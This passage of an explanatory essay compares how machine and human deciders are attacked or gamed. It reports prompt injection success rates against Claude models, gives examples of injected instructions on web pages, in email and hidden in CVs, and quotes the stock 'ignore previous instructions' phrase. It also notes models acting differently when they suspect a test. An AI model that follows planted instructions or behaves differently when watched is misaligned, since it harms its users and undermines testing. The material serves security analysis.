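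| Work | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade | 200 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 (probes) |
| Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 (probes) |
| Web browsing | Professional testers | 10 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 (auto mode) |

A model that resists redirection in one kind of work may not resist it in another. Claude Mythos 5 was about as hard to redirect as Opus 5 in coding, where 0.45% of attempts succeeded. In web browsing without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it 29.7% of the time.

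Attack success rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in computer use 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described it as the company's most robust model yet on the shared benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reported progress for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5.

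Nearly all of these figures come from the company that sells the models. Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

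Even a low success rate can matter when one piece of text reaches many agents. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can put an instruction on a public web page and affect any agent that reads it. If a million agents read the page and 0.2% follow the instruction, the attacker redirects 2,000 of them. Agents that run the same model on similar tasks may also tend to fail together. In the extreme case, one text in 500 would redirect all million agents and the rest would redirect none. The average rate would still be 0.2%, but an attacker who can test texts in advance will publish only the one that works.

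### Removing the weakness or containing it

David C doubts that developers will ever fully prevent prompt injection because he considers language models "inherently confusable". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 in web browsing from 8.0% to 1.4%. The company still regarded a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk and wrote that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection", as quoted by WorkOS. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

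That article was more hopeful about Opus 5 because no attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios with auto mode on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic made a more modest claim, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The modest claim fits the evidence better. With no successes in 1,290 independent attempts, one could be 95% confident that the true rate in such scenarios is below about 0.23%. But if all ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test amounts to only 129 observations, and the limit rises to about 2.3%. Anthropic argues that its two safeguards fail independently because one checks incoming material and the other checks actions, but an attacker may still find one text that gets past both, as with the three payment checks.

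A score of zero can also mean that the attacks are out of date. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original browsing test works on Opus 5, even without the added safeguards, but 3.70% of attempts in its newer test succeed under the same conditions. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past defences with previously reported attack success rates of 0%.

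Other developers try to make the system safe even when the model follows a planted instruction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, which Microsoft developed to prevent indirect prompt injection "deterministically" through information flow control. Fixed rules limit what an agent may do with information based on its source. This fits David C's advice to limit what a model can do, because ordinary software enforces the rules even if the model remains easy to confuse.

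Such rules cannot block every harmful action without also blocking useful ones. In one of the competition's scenarios, a planted instruction makes an email assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline. A rule could easily stop the assistant from sending private files to strangers, but an assistant that sorts email may need permission to mark messages as read. The rules limit the damage to what the assistant's job allows, but that damage may still be serious if the job is approving payments.

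Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so he recommends recording and investigating failed actions. On the Opus 4.5 figures, stopping an attacker after one attempt instead of ten would cut the chance of success from 33.6% to 4.7%. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection and that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target. This protection is weaker for a product that anyone can buy and practise on, such as a car with a sign reader.

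## People who adapt to the rule that assesses them

A lender can't shut out its own applicants the way a company can cut off a stranger who keeps probing its language model, and applicants have good reason to learn how the lender scores them. Many respond by *gaming*, changing their own data or behaviour to get a better decision without becoming better qualified. Much of this is legal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by how many books their parents own, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who know this can improve their child's chances of admission by buying books that nobody reads.

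Gaming is also widespread, and once one person has worked out a method, thousands of others can copy it. Uber drivers have coordinated when they log on and off to influence the company's surge pricing (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024, *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*). In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report that a quick search found more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score".

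An unqualified applicant who games a rule to get accepted is attacking it, because accepting them would be the wrong decision. Such attacks can make up a much larger share of cases than stickers put on stop signs to fool self-driving cars, because almost every applicant wants a favourable decision and few people have any reason to tamper with a sign.

### The pass-mark example

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two moves. The decider publishes a rule, and the applicant may change their data in response, at a cost. The decider wants decisions that are right for the original data.

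The rule f gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing data x into data y. The applicant chooses the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so an applicant whom the rule would reject changes their data if c(x, y) is less than 2 for some y that the rule accepts. The decider can calculate this response in advance for every possible rule and publish the rule that makes the fewest mistakes once everyone has responded.

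Suppose a college has 1,600 applicants whose test scores are spread evenly between 400 and 800, and those with at least 600 are qualified. Passing is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 0.02 in coaching that raises the score without teaching anything useful. An applicant will therefore buy up to 50 points. If the college sets the pass mark at 600, everyone from 550 up passes. (An applicant at exactly 550 would only break even, but such ties make no real difference.)

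| Pass mark | Unqualified applicants who pass | Qualified applicants who fail | Average cost of passing for a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 100 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 700 | 0 | 200 | 0.50 |

With the mark at 600, one applicant in eight games the test and wrongly passes, so the attack share is 12.5% and the attack success rate is 100%. If the college had tried this mark on scores from before it announced the rule, it would have found an average error rate of zero.

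If the mark is raised to 650, all the qualified applicants pass and nobody else does, as before coaching. Nobody below 600 finds it worthwhile to buy enough points, so the attack share falls to zero even though the coaching works as well as before. But the 200 qualified applicants between 600 and 650 now have to pay for coaching to pass, although their original scores already showed they were qualified. On average they spend half the value of passing, the same as the 200 unqualified applicants spent when the mark was 600.

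The solution depends on knowing the cost of gaming. If the price of coaching halves, applicants will buy up to 100 points, and a pass mark of 650 will again admit everyone from 550 up. But the estimate doesn't have to be perfect. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with only a rough model of how hard it is for spammers to change their messages. It still classified more accurately than a standard program, even when there was little gaming.

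The pass-mark example is also easy to solve because the cost depends only on the difference between two scores. Hardt and colleagues show that a program can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for costs of roughly this form. They also prove that, for costs in general, even a good approximation can be too hard to compute.

### Who pays for a stricter mark

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the figure in the table's last column the *social burden*. It is the minimum each qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people, including those who don't spend it. They prove that any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best rule that ignores gaming also imposes a higher social burden. The proof assumes that people have to spend something to look better qualified but nothing to look worse.

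Deciders who care only about accuracy would choose 650 in the example. Milli and colleagues argue that a cutoff between 600 and 650 may be better for everyone taken together, because it would wrongly accept some people but put less burden on qualified ones. They point to American borrowers who could already repay a loan but open credit lines just to improve their scores.

Some people can usually game a rule more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models a decider who must apply the same rule to two groups, one of which has this advantage, as when richer families can afford courses for the SAT, a US college admission test. In the model, the best rule for the decider wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some members of the other.

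Suppose applicants are qualified if their original score is at least 600, and half of them pay 0.01 for each extra point while the other half pay 0.02. The richer half will buy up to 100 points and the poorer half up to 50. A pass mark of 675 then admits rich applicants with original scores of at least 575 and poor applicants with original scores of at least 625. If both groups have the same spread of scores, raising the mark from 650 to 700 leaves the total number of errors unchanged, but replaces wrongly accepted rich applicants with wrongly rejected poor ones.

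Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing coaching for poor applicants can leave both rich and poor applicants worse off. Suppose the college particularly dislikes rejecting qualified people and has therefore set the pass mark at 650. It then pays half the cost of coaching for poor applicants, so that everyone pays 0.01 a point, and raises the mark to 700 to keep out the unqualified. A poor applicant with 650, who used to pass without coaching, now has to spend 0.50. One with 625 has to spend 0.75 instead of 0.50. Rich applicants also have to reach the higher mark, and those between 550 and 600 no longer get in. No applicant is better off. The college gains if avoiding wrong acceptances is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

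### Colombia's poverty score

The largest field study of a gamed score concerns Colombia's Census of the Poor, which scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 on their housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities from 1994 to 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people scored 47 or just below than just above it, and the difference grew over time.

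Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not decide anyone's benefits, and found no jump at 47. The formula does not produce more scores just below the cut-off. Colombia's 1999 recession would have lowered scores generally without creating a sharp break at one number. Officials did not shift interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods either.

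Some records were plainly false. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with 50% of people in the 1993 survey.

They roughly estimate that someone changed the scores of about three million people, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. That would be between 12% and 17% of everyone on the register, depending on whether rural residents are counted. Even 12% is about 60 times the 0.2% attack share that erased the machine's advantage in the earlier break-even example.

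Local officials, rather than the families, seem to have done most of this manipulation. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were closer, but only in the six months before an election. It was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers. These correlations between municipalities don't prove that closer elections cause more cheating, but they fit the idea that politicians were buying votes with benefits.

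Colombia replaced the questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. People manipulated the second census as well, according to a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that Camacho and Conover cite.

### A rule built to withstand disclosure

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a decision-maker can publish its rule and still make good decisions. They built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. Some lenders there collect similar data to decide who gets a loan. Phone records had already proved useful for predicting income and loan repayment.

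To find out how hard each habit is to fake, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change it, for example by making more calls in a given week. Participants found it easier to change how many messages they sent than how many they received, and easier to change texts than calls, which cost more. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much call lengths varied.

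The researchers then built rules that give less weight to habits that are easy to fake. The reason for doing so follows from a little algebra. Suppose each extra text adds β to a person's score, and sending t extra texts costs them c·t²/2. They gain most from sending β/c extra texts, which raises their score by

β²/c

If c were the same for everyone, all scores would rise equally and the decider could subtract the increase. The harm comes from differences in c. With β = 2, a person with c = 1 gains 4 points and a person with c = 4 gains 1, a 3-point gap unrelated to their qualifications. Halving β cuts this distortion by three-quarters, to 0.75 points, but the decider also loses half of the information in the texts.

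In the final test, the researchers offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. Some participants received more information about the rule than others. Disclosing the rule reduced predictive performance by 23% on average for ordinary rules, but by only about 8% for the new rules.

This is strong evidence that gaming harms ordinary rules, because the researchers controlled who knew what. The figures are less certain to hold for real loans, because participants were playing for a modest prize and were explicitly invited to imitate someone else. Borrowers with more at stake might put more effort into gaming, although some might hesitate to mislead a real lender.

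### Secret rules and random rules

Lenders and websites often keep their rules secret and update them from time to time. Secrecy makes gaming harder, because applicants have to guess what will help. But Hardt and colleagues warn that details leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, a decider who kept updating the rule by retraining it on gamed data sometimes performed badly and never settled on a stable rule.

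A decider can also publish a rule that leaves some decisions to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows how this can remove the reason to game the rule. In the pass-mark example, suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero at a score of 575 to certainty at 625. Each extra point then raises the chance by 0.02, which is worth exactly the 0.02 that the point costs, so nobody gains from coaching.

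On average, this rule wrongly accepts 25 of the 100 applicants between 575 and 600 and wrongly rejects 25 between 600 and 625. That is 50 errors in 1,600 decisions, whereas a mark of 650 produces none. But the mark of 650 imposes a total cost on qualified applicants equal to the value of 100 passes, and the random rule imposes no cost on them. If an error does as much harm as losing the value of one pass, the random rule does half as much harm overall. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, the best balance of accuracy and cost to qualified people can always be achieved by a rule that gives nobody a reason to change their data.

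But the college would be tempted to break its promise. If nobody has bought points, the college can trust the scores and could avoid all 50 errors by quietly using a fixed mark of 600. Applicants who expected this would start buying points again. The law may also require a decision-maker to treat applicants with identical records the same way.

Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the information less precise, for example by limiting what the decider may see, which the decider can't easily undo. In some of their examples, noisier information made decisions more accurate when people gamed the score, and equally accurate for two groups, one of which could game it more easily. These are constructed cases, and too much noise would make any score useless.

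### What people believe about the rule

The model assumes that applicants know the rule and respond perfectly. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this assumption on 100 people in the United States, who had to advise a relative on how to spend ten hours improving a college application. A bar chart accurately showed how much weight the admission program gave each part of the application. Each hour spent on a part raised its score, but hours after the fourth raised it less.

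| Parts of the application | Weights | People who found the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part. With four unequally weighted parts, they fell short by an average of 4.1 hours out of ten, and 18 of 24 people spent time on a part where any time was wasted. Participants received the same pay however well they did, so they may have put in less thought than real applicants would.

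Publishing a rule therefore doesn't immediately make everyone good at gaming it. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that this can harm the decider as well as help it. If qualified people underestimate what they need and fall short, the decider loses applicants it wanted. Coaches can also sell the right answer to people who can't work it out, so over time the mistakes may become concentrated among those who can't afford a coach.

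### Gaming and real improvement

Some of the effort people put into meeting a rule makes them better qualified. A student may learn something useful while preparing for a test, and a borrower may pay off debts to raise a credit score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between gaming, which takes less effort, and real improvement, which tends to raise their scores more. It finds that a firm that anticipates gaming sets a stricter threshold, which can push people towards improvement.

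Suppose coaching adds 30 points, costs 0.3 and teaches nothing, while a year of study adds 60 points, costs 0.8 and makes the student qualified. Passing is again worth 1, so doing both, at a total cost of 1.1, is not worthwhile.

| Original score | Response to a mark of 600 | Response to a mark of 630 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 630 | Passes without help | Takes coaching |
| 570 to 600 | Takes coaching | Studies |
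| 540 to 570 | Studies | Gives up |

The stricter mark leads students just below 600 to study instead of getting coached, and unqualified students no longer pass. But it also discourages students further behind who would have studied to reach 600. If scores are spread evenly, the same number of students study under either mark. A stricter mark increases real improvement only if more students are close to the old mark than further below it.

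What a rule measures may matter more than how strict it is. If the only practical way to raise a test score is to learn the subject, a college has no reason to discourage preparation. Björkegren and colleagues point out that gaming can even provide useful information if qualified people find it easier than unqualified people do.

### False entries and hidden text

A stricter pass mark works when raising a score further takes more effort or money. It fails when people can easily claim any score, as when an applicant invents a degree or a clinic bills for a more serious diagnosis than the patient has. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues, which found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

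Hiding a prompt injection in a CV or a research paper also takes almost no effort, and a weak applicant can do it as easily as a strong one. If it worked every time, no pass mark could separate weak applicants from strong ones.

The risk of detection can restore some of the difference, because good applicants have more to lose. Suppose hidden text secures acceptance 20% of the time, leads to automatic rejection 10% of the time, and otherwise has no effect. An applicant with an 80% chance of acceptance without it gains 20% of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 4 points, but loses 10% of the original 80, or 8 points, for a net loss of 4. An applicant with a 10% chance gains 18 points and loses 1. Most applicants who try it would then be weak, and the decider would lose few good ones by rejecting everyone it caught.

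Software can also compare the text in a file with what a person sees on the page, which makes hidden text easier to detect than coaching. But an invented degree is visible on the page, so that check won't find it, and somebody has to contact the university.

### Gaming human assessors

People still have a reason to game an assessment when a person's judgement replaces a published rule. Applicants rehearse for interviews, flatter their interviewers and hire coaches to polish their essays. They also adjust to the kind of assessor they expect. A 2025 study by Goergen and colleagues, cited by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when they know an algorithm will assess them.

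Many US colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, which left more to the judgement of admissions staff. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) reports that demand and prices for test preparation fell in later years, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. So at least some of the gaming changed form. The spending doesn't show whether admission decisions got better or worse, which would depend on whether staff can see through a coached essay more easily than a coached test score.

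Discretion can still make gaming less profitable. If assessors have different tastes and a coach's advice impresses only one in four of them, applicants gain a quarter as much from following it as they would under a fixed rule, so they will pay only a quarter as much for it. This works much like Braverman and Garg's random rule and has the same drawback: two equally good applicants may get different decisions. An assessor can also ask an unexpected question or visit a home. In Colombia, interviewers could see the state of a family's house and ask for identity documents, which made some lies difficult.

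Applicants can also bribe an assessor who has discretion, and superiors can pressure one. Colombian politicians exploited their discretion before they had the scoring formula. Many families believed at first that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities could choose when to hold interviews, so many held more of them around elections. A newspaper headline from October 2000 reported that politicians were offering interviews in exchange for votes. After the formula became known, falsifying answers became the more useful method, even though the scoring program mostly calculated the right score from the answers it received. If those same officials had decided each case by judgement, they would have had the same motive to manipulate the results and fewer obstacles to doing so.

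The fixed formula also made the cheating easier to detect. Camacho and Conover could recalculate scores from the recorded answers, compare them with independent surveys and look for a jump at the cut-off of 47. If officials had approved the families they considered poor, investigators would have had no cut-off to examine and would have had to revisit families to find out who had been wrongly approved.

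## Whether human deciders can be attacked in the same way

The break-even example assumed that attacks succeed 50% of the time against the machine and 5% of the time against the human, but the measured gap between the two varies widely with the kind of attack. People hardly react to small changes in a picture that make a network misclassify it. However, almost a third of employees who receive a well-chosen phishing email fall for it, and a program trained on a model of human choices can steer people about as well as a similar program steers a simple learning algorithm.

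### Pictures altered to fool a network

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small image changes designed to fool neural networks also influence people. In three of the experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people viewed two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered each colour value by no more than 2 to 16 steps on a 256-step scale. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered to make networks classify it as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants had to choose the version that looked more like a cat.

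People chose the version that networks rate as more cat-like 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected if the changes had no effect. With changes of only two steps, people in the experiment with the odd questions chose it in 52% of trials, and a network that was not used to design the changes chose it in 85.3%. The network's rate was more than ten times as far above 50% as the human rate.

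Neither version shows a cat, so the 52% isn't an error rate. Participants made relatively few mistakes when they had to say what a single picture showed, even with changes of 16 steps.

Larger changes did cause mistakes. Veerabadran and colleagues altered pictures by up to 32 steps and showed them only briefly. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than for control pictures, which had the same changes added upside down. With unlimited time, people still confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the control pictures. But the researchers acknowledge that changes this large may simply have covered up useful parts of the animal.

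Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues compared the accuracy of people and networks on attacked pictures in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and allowed the attack to change each colour value by up to 8 steps. Their best network, trained on attacked pictures, classified 74% correctly. They showed people pictures that had fooled this network, and estimated from the answers that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked pictures correctly. They attribute the other 10% to attacks that changed what the picture appeared to show, so that, for instance, a photograph labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse.

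The gap between people and the network looks larger than it is if the network is marked down for pictures that people also misread. If those pictures are all among the 26% that the network got wrong, then out of every 100 pictures it classified 74 of the other 90 correctly, or 82%, while people got nearly all of those 90 right. These figures are rough because the human study was small. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level through larger networks and more training alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time.

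Both comparisons favour people because the researchers designed the attacks against networks. Ford and colleagues' geometric argument applies to any decider that sometimes errs on noisy pictures, so people probably also misjudge some pictures that are close to ordinary ones. Those pictures are hard to find because the usual search measures how each tiny change affects the decider's output, which is easy with a network on one's own computer but impossible with a brain.

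An attacker can use a network as a stand-in for the brain when designing pictures to fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues in which pictures designed against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that pictures designed against a hardened network fool people more easily, and extra time may not help. Hardening a network that reads road signs could therefore also help attackers design signs that mislead drivers, though none of these studies tested this.

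### Choices steered by a trained opponent

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded people doing a simple task and trained a network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained an attacking program on this network until it could steer the network's choices well, and tested the program on new people doing the same task online.

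In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face when their choice earned a reward. To make people prefer one of the squares, the program decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could influence people only through timing. It assigned the favoured square's rewards to turns when people were likely to choose that square, and the other square's rewards to turns when people were unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

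The researchers also trained a separate program, in the same way, to attack Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives. Humans and the algorithm can therefore be compared under attacks designed for each, which the picture studies did not allow. The table shows how often each program got its target to choose the favoured square.

| Attacking program designed for | Result against people | Result against Q-learning |
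|---|---|---|
| People | 70% (76.4% against the imitation) | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% (against the imitation only) | 73.4% |

Each program steered the target it was designed for well, but the other target only slightly. When each target faced an attack designed for it, people were nearly as easy to steer as the algorithm. Testing either target only with the attack designed for the other would have made it look fairly safe. The result can't be extended directly to modern systems, which are far more complex than Q-learning, but it shows that testing people only with attacks designed for machines can be misleading.

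The second task measured how often people made mistakes when they had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The program could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a particular person was responding. The attack raised the average number of errors from 9.5 with a random order (2.7% of trials) to 11.7 (3.3%), a relative increase of 23%.

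The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could entrust some to the program. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the program decided how much to give back. A program trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It made significantly more than a program that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make the outcome fair, reduced the gap between its earnings and the person's.

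CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him as calling the research "theoretical" (CSIRO, 2021). The participants had little at stake, and the program controlled every reward they saw, which few attackers could do outside a game or an app. People also differ in how easily they are steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied manipulated rewards in the first two kinds of task and found that 36% of people resisted. People's behaviour beforehand helped predict who would be steered, with a correlation of −0.60, or about a third of the variation between them.

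### Fake emails at a medical centre

Phishing, in which a fake message gets someone to click a harmful link or hand over a password, is a well-measured attack on human judgement. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre, in 2023. The centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in total. It set its mail filter to let them through, so the results measure people without that protection, much like tests of a language model without added safeguards.

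The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about a change in vacation policy. Dameff (2025) concluded in a conference talk on the trial, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, that "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" Because an attacker can pick the email that works best, an average click rate is as poor a guide to people's reliability under attack as an average error rate is to a machine's.

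By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The average employee received about 7.5 emails, and the overall click rate was 12.7%. If every employee had been equally likely to click on each email, independently of the others, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The measured figure isn't much lower, so the weakness was spread across most of the staff. In the tests of Claude Opus 5 on computer use, by contrast, all the successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios.

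An attacker who needs only one employee to click can succeed even with an email that fools few people. If the Outlook message were sent to 100 people who decided independently, the chance that at least one would click would be 84%. A click doesn't always lead to a breach, but Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study that found phishing to be the most common source of successful breaches, at 16%.

These click rates can't be carried over to other decisions, but they can replace the 5% in the break-even example to show how much human vulnerability matters. If attacks on the human succeed 12.7% of the time, the machine loses its advantage when attackers target 0.24% of decisions, compared with 0.20% before. At 30.8%, the break-even share is 0.47%. Human vulnerability barely affects the result until the human rate comes close to the machine's 50%, so "people get fooled too" is a weak reply unless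 people get fooled almost as often.

### Arguments from a machine

An attacker can also try to persuade an official or a purchasing manager to make a bad decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., preprint, June 2026, since revised) compares human and machine persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the three opinion studies, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further AI moved it.

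| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | Extra shift by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters again, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

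AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds for 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, and the total number predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied.

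AI also did better when money was involved. In a separate study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Changing one's opinion on policy is not the same as making a wrong decision, and giving to charity is hardly harmful. Most of the effect on opinion also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But fading would not protect someone who had already been persuaded to approve a payment.

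These results also affect the comparison of human and machine records. An experienced official's record from before such programs existed includes no attacks by them, so the official may be as untested against such attacks as the new machine that takes over the job.

### The same cues for people and language models

Few experiments have shown people and language models the same misleading material. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, did so with nudges, which are features of how a choice is presented, such as a preselected option. Players in their game picked one of several baskets of hidden prizes and had to pay to reveal what each basket contained. The models were much more susceptible to the nudges than people were, and showing them examples of human play did not eliminate the difference.

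The team later published results for 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Dolan (2026) summarised them in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

| Nudge | People who followed it | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A basket selected in advance | 88% | 99–100% for several models |
| A random basket suggested early in the game | 35% | Much higher for many models |
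| A random basket suggested late in the game | 25% | 7–13% for some models |
| A misleading highlight | 57% | 83–100% for most models |

The misleading highlight is closest to an attack. It made some prizes cheaper to reveal in places that led to a poor choice. Most models followed it at least about one and a half times as often as people did, a much smaller ratio than for the altered pictures. People still followed it more than half the time, so replacing the model with a person would reduce this weakness but not remove it. Some models ignored late suggestions more often than people did.

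Models that reason at length before answering behaved more like people. The researchers estimate that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much, which would tempt companies to use cheaper models that are more easily influenced. Cherep distinguishes nudges from attacks because nudges are part of everyday life and don't require malicious intent, but told Dolan that a third party could exploit a model's sensitivity to nudges.

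### Weird mistakes and plausible lies

Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that language models are "far more gullible than people". In its example, a drive-through customer orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, because people have instincts about risk, learn from others whom to trust, and have procedures to follow at work. They also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and think when something feels wrong. A worker who is unsure can ask the boss, whereas a language model tends to answer anyway.

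The phishing results suggest that this reflex often fails when a request looks routine. A message about vacation policy gave employees little reason to stop and think, and almost a third of them clicked. The essay concedes that con artists can defeat human defences by building trust slowly. It describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

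Some of the worker's protection also comes from the restaurant rather than from human psychology. An owner can require a manager's approval before money leaves the drawer, whether a person or a program takes the orders. The essay recommends a similar arrangement, in which a narrowly trained ordering system refers anything else to a manager. Comparing a worker who has a manager with a model that doesn't therefore also measures the manager's contribution.

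Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that machine errors are stranger than human ones. People tend to make mistakes in subjects they know little about, and they often admit that they don't know. A language model may answer a hard question correctly, then get an easy one wrong with equal confidence. Some tricks that make models break their rules would also work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that a request is a joke. Others would fool no human, such as drawing the key words of a dangerous question out of typed symbols, which one group used to get models to answer.

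A restaurant owner can guess most of the lies that might work on a cashier, because the owner is also human. Nobody can guess the tricks that might work on a language model in the same way, so its makers have to search for them. But strange attacks are not necessarily more common or successful than ordinary lies. People can be oddly inconsistent too. Schneier and Sanders point out that a small change in the wording of an opinion poll can greatly alter the answers.

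### What an attacker gains from a machine target

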